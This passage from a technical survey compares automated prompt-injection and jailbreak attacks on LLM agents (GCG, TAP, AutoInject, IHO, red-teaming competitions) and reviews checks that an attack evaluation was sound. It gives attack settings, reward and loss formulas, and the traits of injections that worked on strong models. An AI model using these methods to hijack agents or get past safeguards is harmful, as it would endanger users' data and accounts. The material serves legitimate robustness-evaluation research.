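In June 2026, Hofer and colleagues published the most direct comparison. They used AgentDojo, a test environment in which an agent works with simulated data such as emails and bank accounts. Each test case pairs a user's task, such as summarizing unread emails, with an injected task that the attacker hides in something the agent will read. The researchers chose 80 of the more than 900 pairs by combining five user tasks with four injected tasks within each of AgentDojo's four settings (Workspace, Banking, Travel and Slack).

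They ran each attack four times from different random starting points, and tested each resulting injection six times because an agent can act differently from one run to the next. Each average success rate on the 80 pairs comes from 1,920 runs of the agent.

GCG put 15 adversarial tokens before the attacker's instruction and 15 after it. With 800 steps and 256 candidates per step, it tried about 205,000 candidates in each run. In TAP, the black-box tree search, GPT-5 wrote the injections and GPT-5-mini scored the agent's responses. TAP kept the injections with the best scores and had GPT-5 write variations on them. It could try only about 100 injections per run.

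Both attacks also have a reusable version, which produces one piece of text that can be wrapped around any instruction. The researchers developed it on 18 training pairs, none of them from the Travel setting.

On Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded 23.0% of the time with injections made for one task, and TAP succeeded 44.6% of the time. With reusable injections, the rates were 24.1% for GCG and 45.2% for TAP. TAP was also faster, taking about 0.6 hours per run for single-task injections, compared with 1.5 hours for GCG. For reusable injections, TAP took 2.4 hours and GCG took 21.9. An attacker would also have to pay for GPT-5, which these times don't reflect.

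The results varied widely between settings. Just stating the attacker's instruction worked about 25% of the time on Slack and 20% on Banking, but almost never on Workspace or Travel. TAP succeeded about 67% of the time on Slack. On Workspace, the hardest setting, reusable GCG did at least as well as TAP.

### What the gradient contributed

To isolate the effect of the gradient, Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's shortlist with random token swaps and left everything else unchanged. On the 40 Slack and Workspace pairs, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and ordinary GCG about 25%. The random version succeeded at least once on about 67% of the pairs (roughly 27), compared with 50% (20) for GCG. This difference could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the gradient made the attack worse, but it does make it unlikely that the gradient helped much.

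Qwen3-4B generates text from left to right, and GCG had the exact gradient for its target sentence, so a broken gradient can't explain this result. The researchers suggest that the loss changes too unevenly from one token to another for a local slope to be a useful guide. Gradient-guided swaps did beat random ones in Geisler and colleagues' tests on chat models, so the gradient is useful in some cases.

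The random version still needs the model's probabilities for the target sentence, because it chooses among the swaps by computing the loss. A black-box attacker, who sees only the agent's text and actions, couldn't run it.

Since the gradient made so little difference, TAP's lead over GCG must come mostly from something else. TAP can rewrite the whole injection, while GCG can change only 30 tokens around a fixed instruction. TAP also gets feedback on what the agent actually did, and it draws on GPT-5's knowledge of how to write persuasive text. Further tests on Qwen3-4B show how much such choices matter:

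| Change to the attack | Test cases | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG: random swaps instead of the gradient | Slack and Workspace | about 25% | about 33% |
| GCG: tokens on both sides of the instruction instead of only after it | Workspace | about 3% | about 14% |
| GCG: aiming at a stated intention instead of the exact tool call | A reduced set | about 5% | about 13% |
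| TAP for one task: GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini as attacker | All 80 pairs | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Reusable TAP: GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini as attacker | All 80 pairs | 10.7% | 45.2% |

An evaluator who kept GCG's original suffix-only layout would have measured about 3% on Workspace and might have concluded that the agent was robust.

Targeting the agent's stated intention, such as "I will delete all files in the directory", more than doubled the average success rate, but the share of pairs with at least one success rose only from about 30% to 35%. Targeting the exact tool call found nearly as many weak points, but the resulting injections worked less reliably.

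In the last row, where GPT-5-mini is the attacker, reusable TAP did worse than reusable GCG (10.7% compared with 24.1%). An evaluator with access only to this weaker attacking model would have reversed the main finding and concluded that gradients work better on agents.

A weak attacking model may fail partly because it refuses to attack. At first, 37% of GPT-5-mini's searches ended with no injection and another 10% ended with a refusal. The model sometimes wrote an injection that warned the agent not to trust the injection. Changing the instructions and the scoring reduced these failures from about 47% to 23%. A low success rate can therefore result from the attacker's safety training rather than the target's.

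TAP's scores were also unreliable. Of the attacks that GPT-5-mini judged successful against Qwen3-4B, only 52.3% had worked. TAP stops searching once the score is high enough, so some searches probably ended too soon, and a better judge might have raised the 45%.

### Reading the GPT-5 result

Against GPT-5, TAP succeeded on only 4.5% of attempts with injections made for a single task and 4.7% with reusable ones. But over the four runs, the reusable injections succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs (24 of 80), compared with about 14% for the single-task injections.

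The successes were therefore concentrated on a minority of pairs. On the pairs where the attack ever worked, the average success rate per attempt was about

4.7% / 0.30 ≈ 16%

for the reusable injections and 4.5% / 0.14 ≈ 32% for the others. An attacker who can choose the situation faces a much weaker system than the 4.7% suggests. The remaining pairs may not be safe either. If the 24 attempts on a pair were independent, a success rate of up to about 12% would still be consistent with no successes.

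GCG scored below 1% on GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-5's weights, so Hofer and colleagues optimized the injections on small open models and then tried them on GPT-5. The score therefore measures how well the injections transfer, not how well GCG would work using GPT-5's own gradients. Only OpenAI, or someone it gave access to, could test that.

The researchers also tested transfer from Qwen3-4B to seven other models, using 20 task pairs and only injections that had worked at least once on the original model. Reusable injections succeeded 47.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B, 36.0% on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and 29.6% on one with 235 billion. The rate was 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Since the injections still often worked on a Qwen model nearly sixty times larger than the original, model size alone doesn't explain the low rates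 on the other companies' models.

TAP's successes on GPT-5 suggest why a search over tokens might work poorly even with full access. Injections written as commands from an authority often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt but mostly failed on GPT-5. The ones that worked on GPT-5 looked like a normal part of the document, such as payment details on a bill, or like a step the user's task required. GCG would be unlikely to produce such text by changing 30 tokens around a fixed instruction.

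### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write short suffixes for injections. Their method, AutoInject, needs no gradient from the target.

As in Yin and colleagues' training, a group of attacks that all fail teaches the attacker nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore have another language model compare each new suffix x with the best one so far, x*, and estimate the probability that x is better. The reward is

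R = 0.7 × (injected task done) + 0.3 × (user's task done) + γ × P(x is better than x*)

where each of the first two terms is normally 0 or 1. The weight γ starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.1 halfway through the query budget. Suppose eight suffixes all fail, and the agent completes the user's task every time. The first two terms give each suffix the same reward of 0.3, so only the third can tell them apart. This makes the reward partly a surrogate objective, because the comparing model judges the wording without seeing how the target reacts to it.

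With up to 260 queries per task pair, AutoInject succeeded on 58.0% of AgentDojo's pairs against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48.0% against GPT-4.1-nano and 11.5% against GPT-5-nano. The best of six hand-written attacks reached 23.6%, 20.5% and 1.6% against the same models, respectively.

Chen and colleagues also report that AutoInject beat both GCG and TAP on Qwen3-4B, with a success rate of 42.5% compared with 23.0% and 36.6%. This comparison is probably unfair, because AutoInject's rate appears to count a pair as broken if any of up to 260 queries succeeded, while the other two figures, which come from Hofer and colleagues, are averages over individual attempts. TAP averaged 36.6% with GPT-5-mini as the attacker and 44.6% with the stronger GPT-5. The share of pairs broken at least once can't be lower than the average per attempt, so TAP with GPT-5 must have broken at least 44.6% of the pairs. However,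 AutoInject's attacking model is tiny compared with either GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini.

The comparisons within the study are more informative. Chen and colleagues built a random search that mutates 30% of a suffix's tokens at a time, and gave it the same reward and query budget as AutoInject, the trained attacker. The random search reached 34.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.8% on GPT-5-nano, well below AutoInject. On GPT-4.1-nano, an easier target, random search and AutoInject were close, at 45.0% and 48.0% respectively.

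A test on AgentDojo's 144 Banking pairs separated the effects of training and feedback:

| Version of the attack | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoInject | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| No comparison feedback | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| No training of the attacking model | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Neither | 90.5% | 17.4% |

Without training or feedback, the attack samples many suffixes from a small model and keeps the best. This broke nine tenths of the pairs on GPT-4.1-nano, and repeated sampling was similarly enough against some chat models. On GPT-5-nano, adding both training and feedback doubled the success rate.

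AutoInject also broke 7 of 32 difficult pairs on Meta-SecAlign-70B, the model trained to resist prompt injection, while hand-written attacks broke at most one. The gradient-based methods in *Claudini* succeeded every time on the same model, but they only had to make it output one chosen word. Completing an injected task in AgentDojo requires the right tool calls and details, so the two results don't show which kind of attack is stronger.

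### Choosing a tool, where gradients do as well

Gradient-based attacks can match gradient-free ones when the agent only has to make one short, predictable choice. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studies how an agent picks a tool from a large library. A search program first retrieves the tool descriptions, usually five, that best match the user's request. The language model then names the tool to use. The attacker publishes a malicious tool with a description written to make the agent choose it.

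The attacker has no access to the target system and optimizes the tool's description on substitute models. In the gradient-based version, the attacker optimizes one part of the description to match likely requests and another to make a Llama 3 8B model output the tool's name. In the gradient-free version, a larger Llama model writes the description and improves it through a tree search similar to TAP.

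On average across eight target models, the gradient-based and gradient-free versions of the attack both succeeded about 94% of the time on the MetaTool benchmark. On the ToolBench benchmark, the gradient-based version succeeded 89% of the time and the gradient-free version 84%. The gradient helped most on Llama 3 8B, the model it came from, where it raised the success rate on ToolBench from 78% to 96%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the gradient-free version did slightly better in three of four comparisons.

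The comparison is limited because the two versions used substitute models of different sizes, and the gradient-based version started from text that the gradient-free method had written for the retrieval step. But it shows that text optimized with gradients can transfer between model families. On MetaTool, descriptions optimized on Llama 3 8B succeeded 92% of the time on GPT-4o, while Hofer and colleagues' injections almost never transferred to GPT-5.

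The newer target may account for some of that difference. The task is also far easier for the attacker. The user wants the agent to pick a tool, so the malicious description doesn't have to interrupt anything, and the required output is a short name that Shi and colleagues could specify in advance.

### New attacks and repeated attempts

People can find attacks that both kinds of automated search miss. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at the time one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's standard attacks. Red teamers from the US and UK institutes wrote new attacks for this model using some of the Workspace tasks, then tested them on others. The success rate was 81%, compared with 11% for the strongest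 existing attack. The new attacks also worked well in the other three settings, which the red teamers hadn't used to develop them.

CAISI also repeated attacks on five injected tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. In about a fifth of the cases, all 25 attempts failed, so the chance of success must have varied greatly from case to case, as it did with chat models.

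More recent models show the same gap between old attacks and adaptive ones. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models as web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. Fixed injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of the tasks. When the attacker could revise each injection in response to the agent, with up to 64 attempts per task, the success rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% for the others. The increase reflects both better injections and more attempts, so it doesn't measure the effect of adaptation alone.

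The largest tests with human attackers are public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one from March and April 2025, in which people attacked agents running on 22 models. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later competition that dealt only with indirect prompt injection. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and hid this from the user in its final response. Participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, which would be unusual for a real attacker.

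Every model failed at least once. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. Attacks on it succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, though participants found a successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in every scenario. These rates include early experiments by people with varying skill, so they don't measure how often a finished attack succeeds. They also leave out cases in which the agent took the harmful action but didn't hide it.

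The number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, without the flattening that should have appeared if participants had been running out of ways to attack a model. But they could reuse an approach that had worked, so the steady rise doesn't necessarily mean that they kept finding new weaknesses. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026.

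The competition also helps explain why Hofer and colleagues' GCG injections failed on GPT-5. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other models, the ones that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes the same asymmetry. People wrote these attacks without gradients, so gradient-based attacks are not the only ones that transfer poorly from weak models to strong ones.

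### The length and kind of task

An attack can also fail because the user's task or the injected task is long, whether or not the attack uses gradients.

*Where You Inject Matters* (2026) tested coding agents on user tasks made up of one, two to three, or four to five smaller tasks. Attacks succeeded more often when the user's task was shorter. In a separate test, it made little difference whether the agent read the injected material first, second, third or fourth. Success rates were between 3.5% and 6.8%, with overlapping margins of error.

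Longer injected tasks give the agent more chances to stop or make a mistake. One of CAISI's five tasks was to send a harmless email. Another was to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and the sent message, and then send the user a ransom demand. CAISI found that success rates varied widely between tasks and that the rate for stealing the files was low. It warns that an average can hide a rare but very damaging failure.

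Tests of gradient-based attacks tend to leave out long tasks. For a white-box attack on AgentDojo, *Heads of Security* (2026) started with 675 task pairs on which a fixed attack had failed. It kept only the 187 pairs that needed a single tool call and had a prompt short enough for the attack to fit in memory, then tested 100 of them. A success rate from such a test can't be compared directly with one from human attackers who face the whole range of tasks, because the gradient-based attack has easier goals.

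The kind of goal matters too. *BrowseSafe++* distinguishes between goals that only require a particular answer and goals that require the agent to change something in an application. The table gives success rates for the adaptive attack on five of the seven models:

| Model | Goals that need only an answer | Goals that need a change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 28.5% |
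| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The Kimi K2 results show that agents can carry out most of these changes. Claude Sonnet 5 is newer and unlikely to be less capable of making them, so its 7.9% probably reflects greater caution about taking actions. This is some of the better evidence that a low success rate can mean real resistance, at least to this attack with up to 64 attempts.

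Evaluators can also overestimate an agent's safety because of the attack goals they choose. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested seven models on AgentDojo, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. With fixed goals, attacks succeeded at most 2.2% of the time on the first attempt. When the goal was an incorrect action close to the user's task, they succeeded 3.4% to 16.4% of the time on the first attempt and 7.5% to 32.4% within three attempts. When the goal was a harmful action close to the task, they succeeded 1.4% to 5.7% of the time on the first attempt.

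### Agents too weak to carry out the attack

To count as a success, an attack usually has to make the agent attempt the injected task, and the agent then has to complete it:

P(success) = P(agent attempts the task) × P(agent completes it, given that it attempts it)

Only the first factor concerns resistance to the attack. An agent that always obeys the attacker but gets each step right 90% of the time will complete an eight-step injected task only 43% of the time.

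AgentDojo provides a way to estimate the second factor by giving the agent the injected task as an ordinary user request. Suppose the agent completes the task 30% of the time when the user requests it and 15% of the time when an attacker injects it. If the agent is equally competent in both cases, the attack took control in about half of the attempts. An evaluator who looked only at the 15% would greatly overestimate the agent's resistance.

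Hofer and colleagues found that Gemma3-4B resisted attacks better than Qwen3-4B but was also worse at the users' tasks when no attack was present. They suggest that some of its apparent robustness comes from a limited ability to follow complex instructions for using tools. If so, a more capable version of the same model could be easier to attack.

More capable models aren't always more vulnerable. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, models with higher scores on a difficult science test had slightly lower attack success rates, although the correlation was weak (−0.31) and could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi. Once models are good enough to complete the injected tasks, their safety training seems to matter more than their general ability.

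The test itself can also stop an agent from finishing. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection on 19 models, reports an average attack success rate of 19.6%, but only 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A cost limit had cut that model's runs short, and the paper warns against treating the low rate as robustness.

Asking the user a question has a similar effect. GPT-5 often responded to an injection by asking for more details, and Chen and colleagues saw Claude Haiku 4.5 do this consistently. AgentDojo is designed for agents that act immediately, so the attack fails. In real use, the question might alert the user, or the user might approve the action without reading it carefully, so the failed attack shows only that the agent didn't act without asking.

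Evaluators can separate some of these cases by recording more than success or failure. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) sorted 14,560 runs of an agent system into several outcomes. One automated judge found that the agent completed the attacker's task in 5.6% of runs, complied partly in 2.0% and explicitly refused in 68.4%. In another 21.6%, the agent read the malicious content but neither refused nor met the criteria for partial success. A second judge found almost the same rate of full success, 5.3%, but put partial compliance at 7.3%, so the judges agreed much more closely on whether the agent finished the task than on whether the attack had influenced it.

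## How to check that a failed attack was a fair test

An evaluator whose attack has failed can test the attack itself. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for doing this with image classifiers, based on mistakes that had made weak defences look strong. They call the items neither necessary nor sufficient, since a useless defence could satisfy all of them and adversarial training, one of the strongest defences at the time, does not.

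Simple checks can expose serious errors. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) applies such checks to an image defence called Sabre. In the developers' own results, the classifier was more accurate under a 100-step attack than under a single-step one, although the longer attack should be much stronger. The developers also reported 30% accuracy for an established defence that should have scored above 90%. Correcting one line of code was enough to break Sabre.

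### Comparing the gradient with random changes

On images, a defence is probably obfuscating the gradient if a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking this image by image, because a gradient-based attack can do better on average and still fail on some images where the gradient-free attack succeeds. They also suggest comparing the gradient-based attack with at least 10,000 random changes to each image.

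On text, the same result is harder to interpret, because random token swaps did at least as well as GCG even on an ordinary left-to-right agent. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* gives another example, using Llama 3 8B behind a filter that rejects improbable text. A GCG-style search that picked its swaps without a gradient succeeded on 88.0% of 50 harmful requests after 100 steps. With gradient-based swaps, three runs scored 42%, 82% and 4%, an average of 42.7%. An evaluator who ran the gradient-based attack only once could therefore have concluded that it usually worked or that it almost never did.

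One check is to compare gradient-based swaps with random ones on both an ordinary model and the system under test, running each search several times. If gradient-based swaps beat random ones only on the ordinary model, the attack can use a good gradient, but something about the system under test has made the gradient less useful. If random swaps do as well on both, the gradient was never much help, and the attack's failure on the system under test is weak evidence of robustness.

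### Comparing predicted and actual changes in loss

GCG predicts how much each token swap will change the loss, then computes the true loss for 512 of the swaps. An evaluator can record both numbers for each of these 512 swaps and calculate their correlation without running the model again. A clearly positive correlation shows that the gradient points towards better tokens. A correlation near zero suggests that it doesn't, although the attack may still make progress by testing many candidates.

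The 512 swaps all come from GCG's shortlist, so their predicted changes may be too similar to produce much correlation. The evaluator should add some swaps from the whole vocabulary and check whether the shortlisted ones lower the loss more often. Sampling error also weakens the correlation. If it makes up half the variance in the measured changes, as it might in a diffusion model, a true correlation of 0.40 will appear as about 0.28.

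For images, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, test whether the loss is stable enough for a gradient to be useful. They measure the loss L₀ at an image and the losses Lᵢ at 100 random points very close to it, then compute the average relative change:

V = average of |L₀ − Lᵢ| / |L₀|

If V is 10% or more, they treat the gradient as unreliable and average it over many nearby points. This is one of six automatic indicators. The others detect a missing gradient, a successful input that the attack found but discarded, a search that stopped too soon, an attack that works only on a stand-in for the real system, and an attack that fails even with no limits. Successful inputs were discarded because of a bug in the four most popular Python attack libraries, which returned the last image in the search even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier.

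Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defences whose original evaluations were flawed, using 100 images for each. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy under attack before and after the problems were fixed.

| Defence | Main problems detected | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Missing gradient | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Unstable loss, discarded successes, search too short | 67% | 9% |
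| Random image transformations | Unstable loss, discarded successes, search too short | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble of varied networks | Search too short | 48% | 0% |
| Detector for attacked images | Search too short | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Missing gradient, attack aimed at a stand-in | 74% | 1% |
| Classifier with a rejection option | Search too short | 75% | 3% |

None of the six indicators flagged a problem in two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network that kept 48% accuracy. But Pintor and colleagues warn that the indicators detect only known problems, so a stronger attack may still succeed when none of them flags anything.

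### Adding more compute

If doubling the number of steps raises the success rate, the original search was too short. In the Llama 3 test, for example, the success rate rose from 88.0% to 99.3% when the researchers allowed up to 500 steps instead of 100.

A flat loss curve is harder to interpret, because the attack may have reached the best possible loss or may be stuck. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran a standard image attack for 1,000 steps with each of seven step sizes. Its loss levelled off every time, but an attack that adjusted its own step size reached a better value, which showed that the standard attack had stopped improving well short of the best possible loss.

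Restarting the search from different points can reveal whether it is stuck. In the Llama 3 test, the success rate was 88.0% when each search started from a suffix that had worked on the previous request, but 36.0% without this warm start.

Some attacks fail even with extra compute because they optimize the wrong input or attack the wrong system. When the researchers ignored the filter during the search, the success rate fell from 88.0% to 8.0%. When they didn't ensure that the model would receive exactly the tokens they had optimized, the rate fell to 9.3%. An evaluator should therefore check that the loss computed during the search matches the loss when the finished text passes through the whole system.

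### Removing the attacker's limits

Image attacks normally limit how much each pixel can change. If an evaluator removes the limit, the attack should always succeed, because it could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. If the attack still fails, it must be getting stuck before it finds an image that works.

Pintor and colleagues ran this check on six published defences. The search failed on two to ten of the ten images tested, depending on the defence and the attack. The attacks were therefore imperfect, but Pintor and colleagues didn't report stronger attacks that lowered the defences' accuracy, so the published accuracy figures may not be far off.

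The check works poorly for language models. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that automated attacks on these models often fail even with no limit on the prompt, and that breaking a model can take considerable manual effort. An evaluator working with images knows that a successful input exists and roughly what it looks like, but nobody has a prompt that is certain to work on a language model. If an unlimited attack fails, the attack could be weak or the model could be robust.

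An evaluator can give the attacker access that should guarantee success, such as control over the model's input embeddings. Schwinn and Geisler reasoned this way when they found the original attack success rates against circuit breakers suspiciously low. If an embedding attack fails on a downloaded model, the cause is probably a bug, a poor objective or bad settings. If it succeeds, the gradient and the objective are at least usable, and the remaining difficulty is finding real tokens that work. For a diffusion model, the evaluator could let the attacker write part of the reply, as DIJA does. This would check that the model can produce harmful content and that the judge can recognize it, but it wouldn't test the search for a prompt.

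### Planting a weakness

A more direct check is to build a weakness into a system and see whether the attack finds it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a way to do this for image classifiers without changing most of the network.

The researchers start with one image and generate many slightly altered copies. Some are well within the attacker's limit on pixel changes, and others are exactly at the limit. They then remove the classifier's last layer and train a new one to separate the two groups. If the new layer can't separate them perfectly, they skip the image. Otherwise, the new classifier puts the original image in the first group and the copies at the limit in the second. Each of those copies is therefore a successful attack, and a good attack should find one of them or something similar.

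Zimmermann and colleagues ran this test, with a planted weakness, on many images and required an attack to succeed at least 95% of the time. They also ran a random attack with about the same number of tries. If the random attack does nearly as well, the planted weakness is too easy to find and the test proves little. They recommend starting with a very hard version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. The attack passes if it then does much better than the random attack.

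The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. In one evaluation, the attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues traced this to a setting that changed the network's behaviour during the attack. They corrected the setting and increased the attack's steps from 20 to 75. The attack then passed the test with a perfect score and reduced the real defence's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

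Defences that include a detector need an additional test, because an attack might find the planted weakness while ignoring the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore reverse the goal, so that the attack must find an input that the detector flags. One attack scored 26% on the normal test and 63% on the reversed one. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and lowered the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

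Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked correctly, but the evaluators ran it with the wrong labels, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, random guessing found the planted weakness more than 75% of the time. Four of the improved attacks failed the test even though they broke the real defences. Passing is therefore only a minimum requirement, and failing means the attack is probably too weak to support a claim of robustness, though the defence may still be robust.

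### Planted weaknesses for sampling, denoising and agents

The method needs changes for a language model, whose last layer chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. An evaluator could fine-tune a copy of the model so that certain suffixes make it write a harmless code word. A program can detect the code word exactly, which removes judge error from the test.

No search could find a single secret suffix among 32,000²⁰ possibilities, so the planted weakness must be broader. For example, the evaluator could pick 200 trigger tokens and train the model to respond when a 20-token suffix contains at least five of them. About one random suffix in 7.3 million would qualify, so 256,000 random tries would have about a 3.5% chance of finding one. If each trigger token makes the code word slightly more likely, a search can make gradual progress. Random swaps guided by the loss may then succeed too, so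 the evaluator should run them as a second control.

If a model samples its answers, the trigger might produce the code word only 5% of the time. An attack that finds a working suffix but scores only one answer would then record a failure 95% of the time. Scoring 50 answers would raise the chance that the code word appears at least once to 92%. If the finished suffix contains the trigger tokens but the attack was recorded as a failure, the search succeeded and the evaluator sampled too few answers.

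For a diffusion model, the evaluator could plant one weakness that affects the model's predictions when the reply is fully masked, and another that affects them only when about half the reply is in place. An attack that finds only the first is poor at finding weaknesses in later denoising steps, perhaps because its random masks rarely resemble the partly finished replies that the model produces.

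For an agent, a trigger in an email could cause a harmless tool call, such as creating a calendar entry with a particular title. Versions that require one, three or five steps before the call would show how quickly the attack's performance falls as the chain gets longer. If the attack is gradient-based, the weakness has to be in the model's weights, because a rule in the surrounding software would have no gradient and only a black-box attack could be expected to find it.

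Fine-tuning might create a weakness that is much easier or harder to find than natural ones. An evaluator who already has a working attack could run a more natural test by replacing a few tokens in a successful suffix, confirming that the changed suffix no longer works, and seeing whether the search can repair it. The known attack must be of a kind that the search can produce, so a nested prompt would be no use for testing GCG.

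### What a certificate can add

Attacks give an upper limit on robustness and certificates give a lower limit, so true robustness lies between them. Schwinn and colleagues note that the gap between these limits was already large for image classifiers and is even larger for language models.

The certificates in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* apply to a safety detector, a language model instructed to flag harmful requests. In one version, the software makes many copies of a request, masks each token with probability β, and flags the request if the detector finds a large enough share of the copies harmful.

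The proof is short. If an attacker replaces d tokens, random masking hides all of them with probability β^d. In those copies, the detector sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. If it originally flagged a share p of the copies, the share under attack must be at least

p − (1 − β^d)

As long as this is above the threshold for flagging a request, no replacement of d tokens can get past the detector.

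When the method replaced tokens with random ones from the vocabulary instead of masking them, a detector using GPT-4o could withstand an average of 2.02 token changes anywhere in a request. That is close to the best result one could expect on these short requests. The researchers estimated that changing about three tokens usually removes a request's harmful meaning, and the detector should then no longer flag it.

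For suffix attacks, the researchers added padding after the request and certified changes within a region that included the padding. With β = 0.25, the masking version using Llama 3 8B withstood an average of 6.57 changes. Even a perfect detector could have withstood only seven, because 0.25⁸ is below the threshold. Withstanding 20 changes, the length of a standard GCG suffix, would require masking at least 61% of the tokens, leaving little text for the detector to classify.

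The guarantee also depends on a very sensitive detector. The threshold was 0.0046%, so about one flagged copy in 22,000 was enough to block a request. In a smaller comparison, raising the threshold to 10% reduced the average certified number of changes to zero. Computing each certificate took a million copies of the request.

A 20-token suffix reduced refusals to between 0% and 2% for models with non-random defences, but models with randomized defences still refused 62% to 88% of the time. The researchers think the higher rate mostly reflects a weak attack, because 20 tokens should be enough to disguise a harmful request. Their example is a suffix that asks the model to explain why the request is dangerous. But that suffix arguably makes the request harmless, so a detector that lets it through hasn't failed.

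For a 20-token suffix, the attack shows that these randomized defences are at most 62% to 88% robust, and the certificate gives no guarantee. The certificate also covers only a detector's decision, whereas the attack results are based on refusals by the whole system, identified using a fixed list of phrases.

### AutoAttack, a standard test for images

Evaluators would need fewer of these checks if they had a reference attack that worked well on most systems. For image classifiers, Croce and Hein built one called AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two follow the gradient with different loss functions, a third uses the gradient to look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and the fourth is a random search that uses no gradient.

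The gradient attacks choose their own step size. At set points in the search, they halve it if fewer than 75% of the recent steps improved the loss. One of them also avoids a common cause of missing gradients. When a classifier is extremely confident, the usual loss has a gradient so close to zero that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the classifier's scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing any of its decisions. Croce and Hein's alternative divides one difference between scores by another:

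loss = −(z_y − largest other score) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 does not change the result.

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It measured lower accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, and for 13 models the accuracy was more than 10% lower. By 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench had used AutoAttack to assess more than 120 models. RobustBench also flags an evaluation as suspicious if AutoAttack's random search beats its gradient-based attacks.

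Pintor and colleagues' experiments show why evaluators should try more than one kind of attack. A model defended by defensive distillation kept 99% accuracy under the attack with the usual loss, but 0% under the one with the alternative loss. The usual loss worked far better against the detector for attacked images, leaving 3% accuracy compared with 68% for the alternative. Neither could attack JPEG compression directly. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and say evaluators should also use adaptive attacks.

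### Indirect Harmfulness Optimization

No equivalent exists for language models. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* proposes Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), described earlier, as a step towards one. IHO trains an attacking model to prefer high-scoring prompts. It needs only the target's finished responses, so it can still run when a filter blocks gradients.

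The attacking model is LLaDA's base version, which fills in a prompt of 32 masked tokens. The target responds to each prompt, and a judge called StrongREJECT scores the response from 0 to 1. For each harmful request, IHO pairs prompts from the top 3% of scores with prompts from the bottom 3%. The better prompts must score at least 0.35. It then trains the attacker to minimize

−log σ(β[log(π(p⁺)/π₀(p⁺)) − log(π(p⁻)/π₀(p⁻))])

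where p⁺ is the better prompt and p⁻ the worse one. π is the probability that the current attacker writes a prompt, π₀ is the same probability for the original model, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the attacker becomes more likely to write the better prompt and less likely to write the worse one. The constant β controls how strongly training holds the attacker to its original behaviour. IHO repeats the process for six rounds, with new prompts each time.

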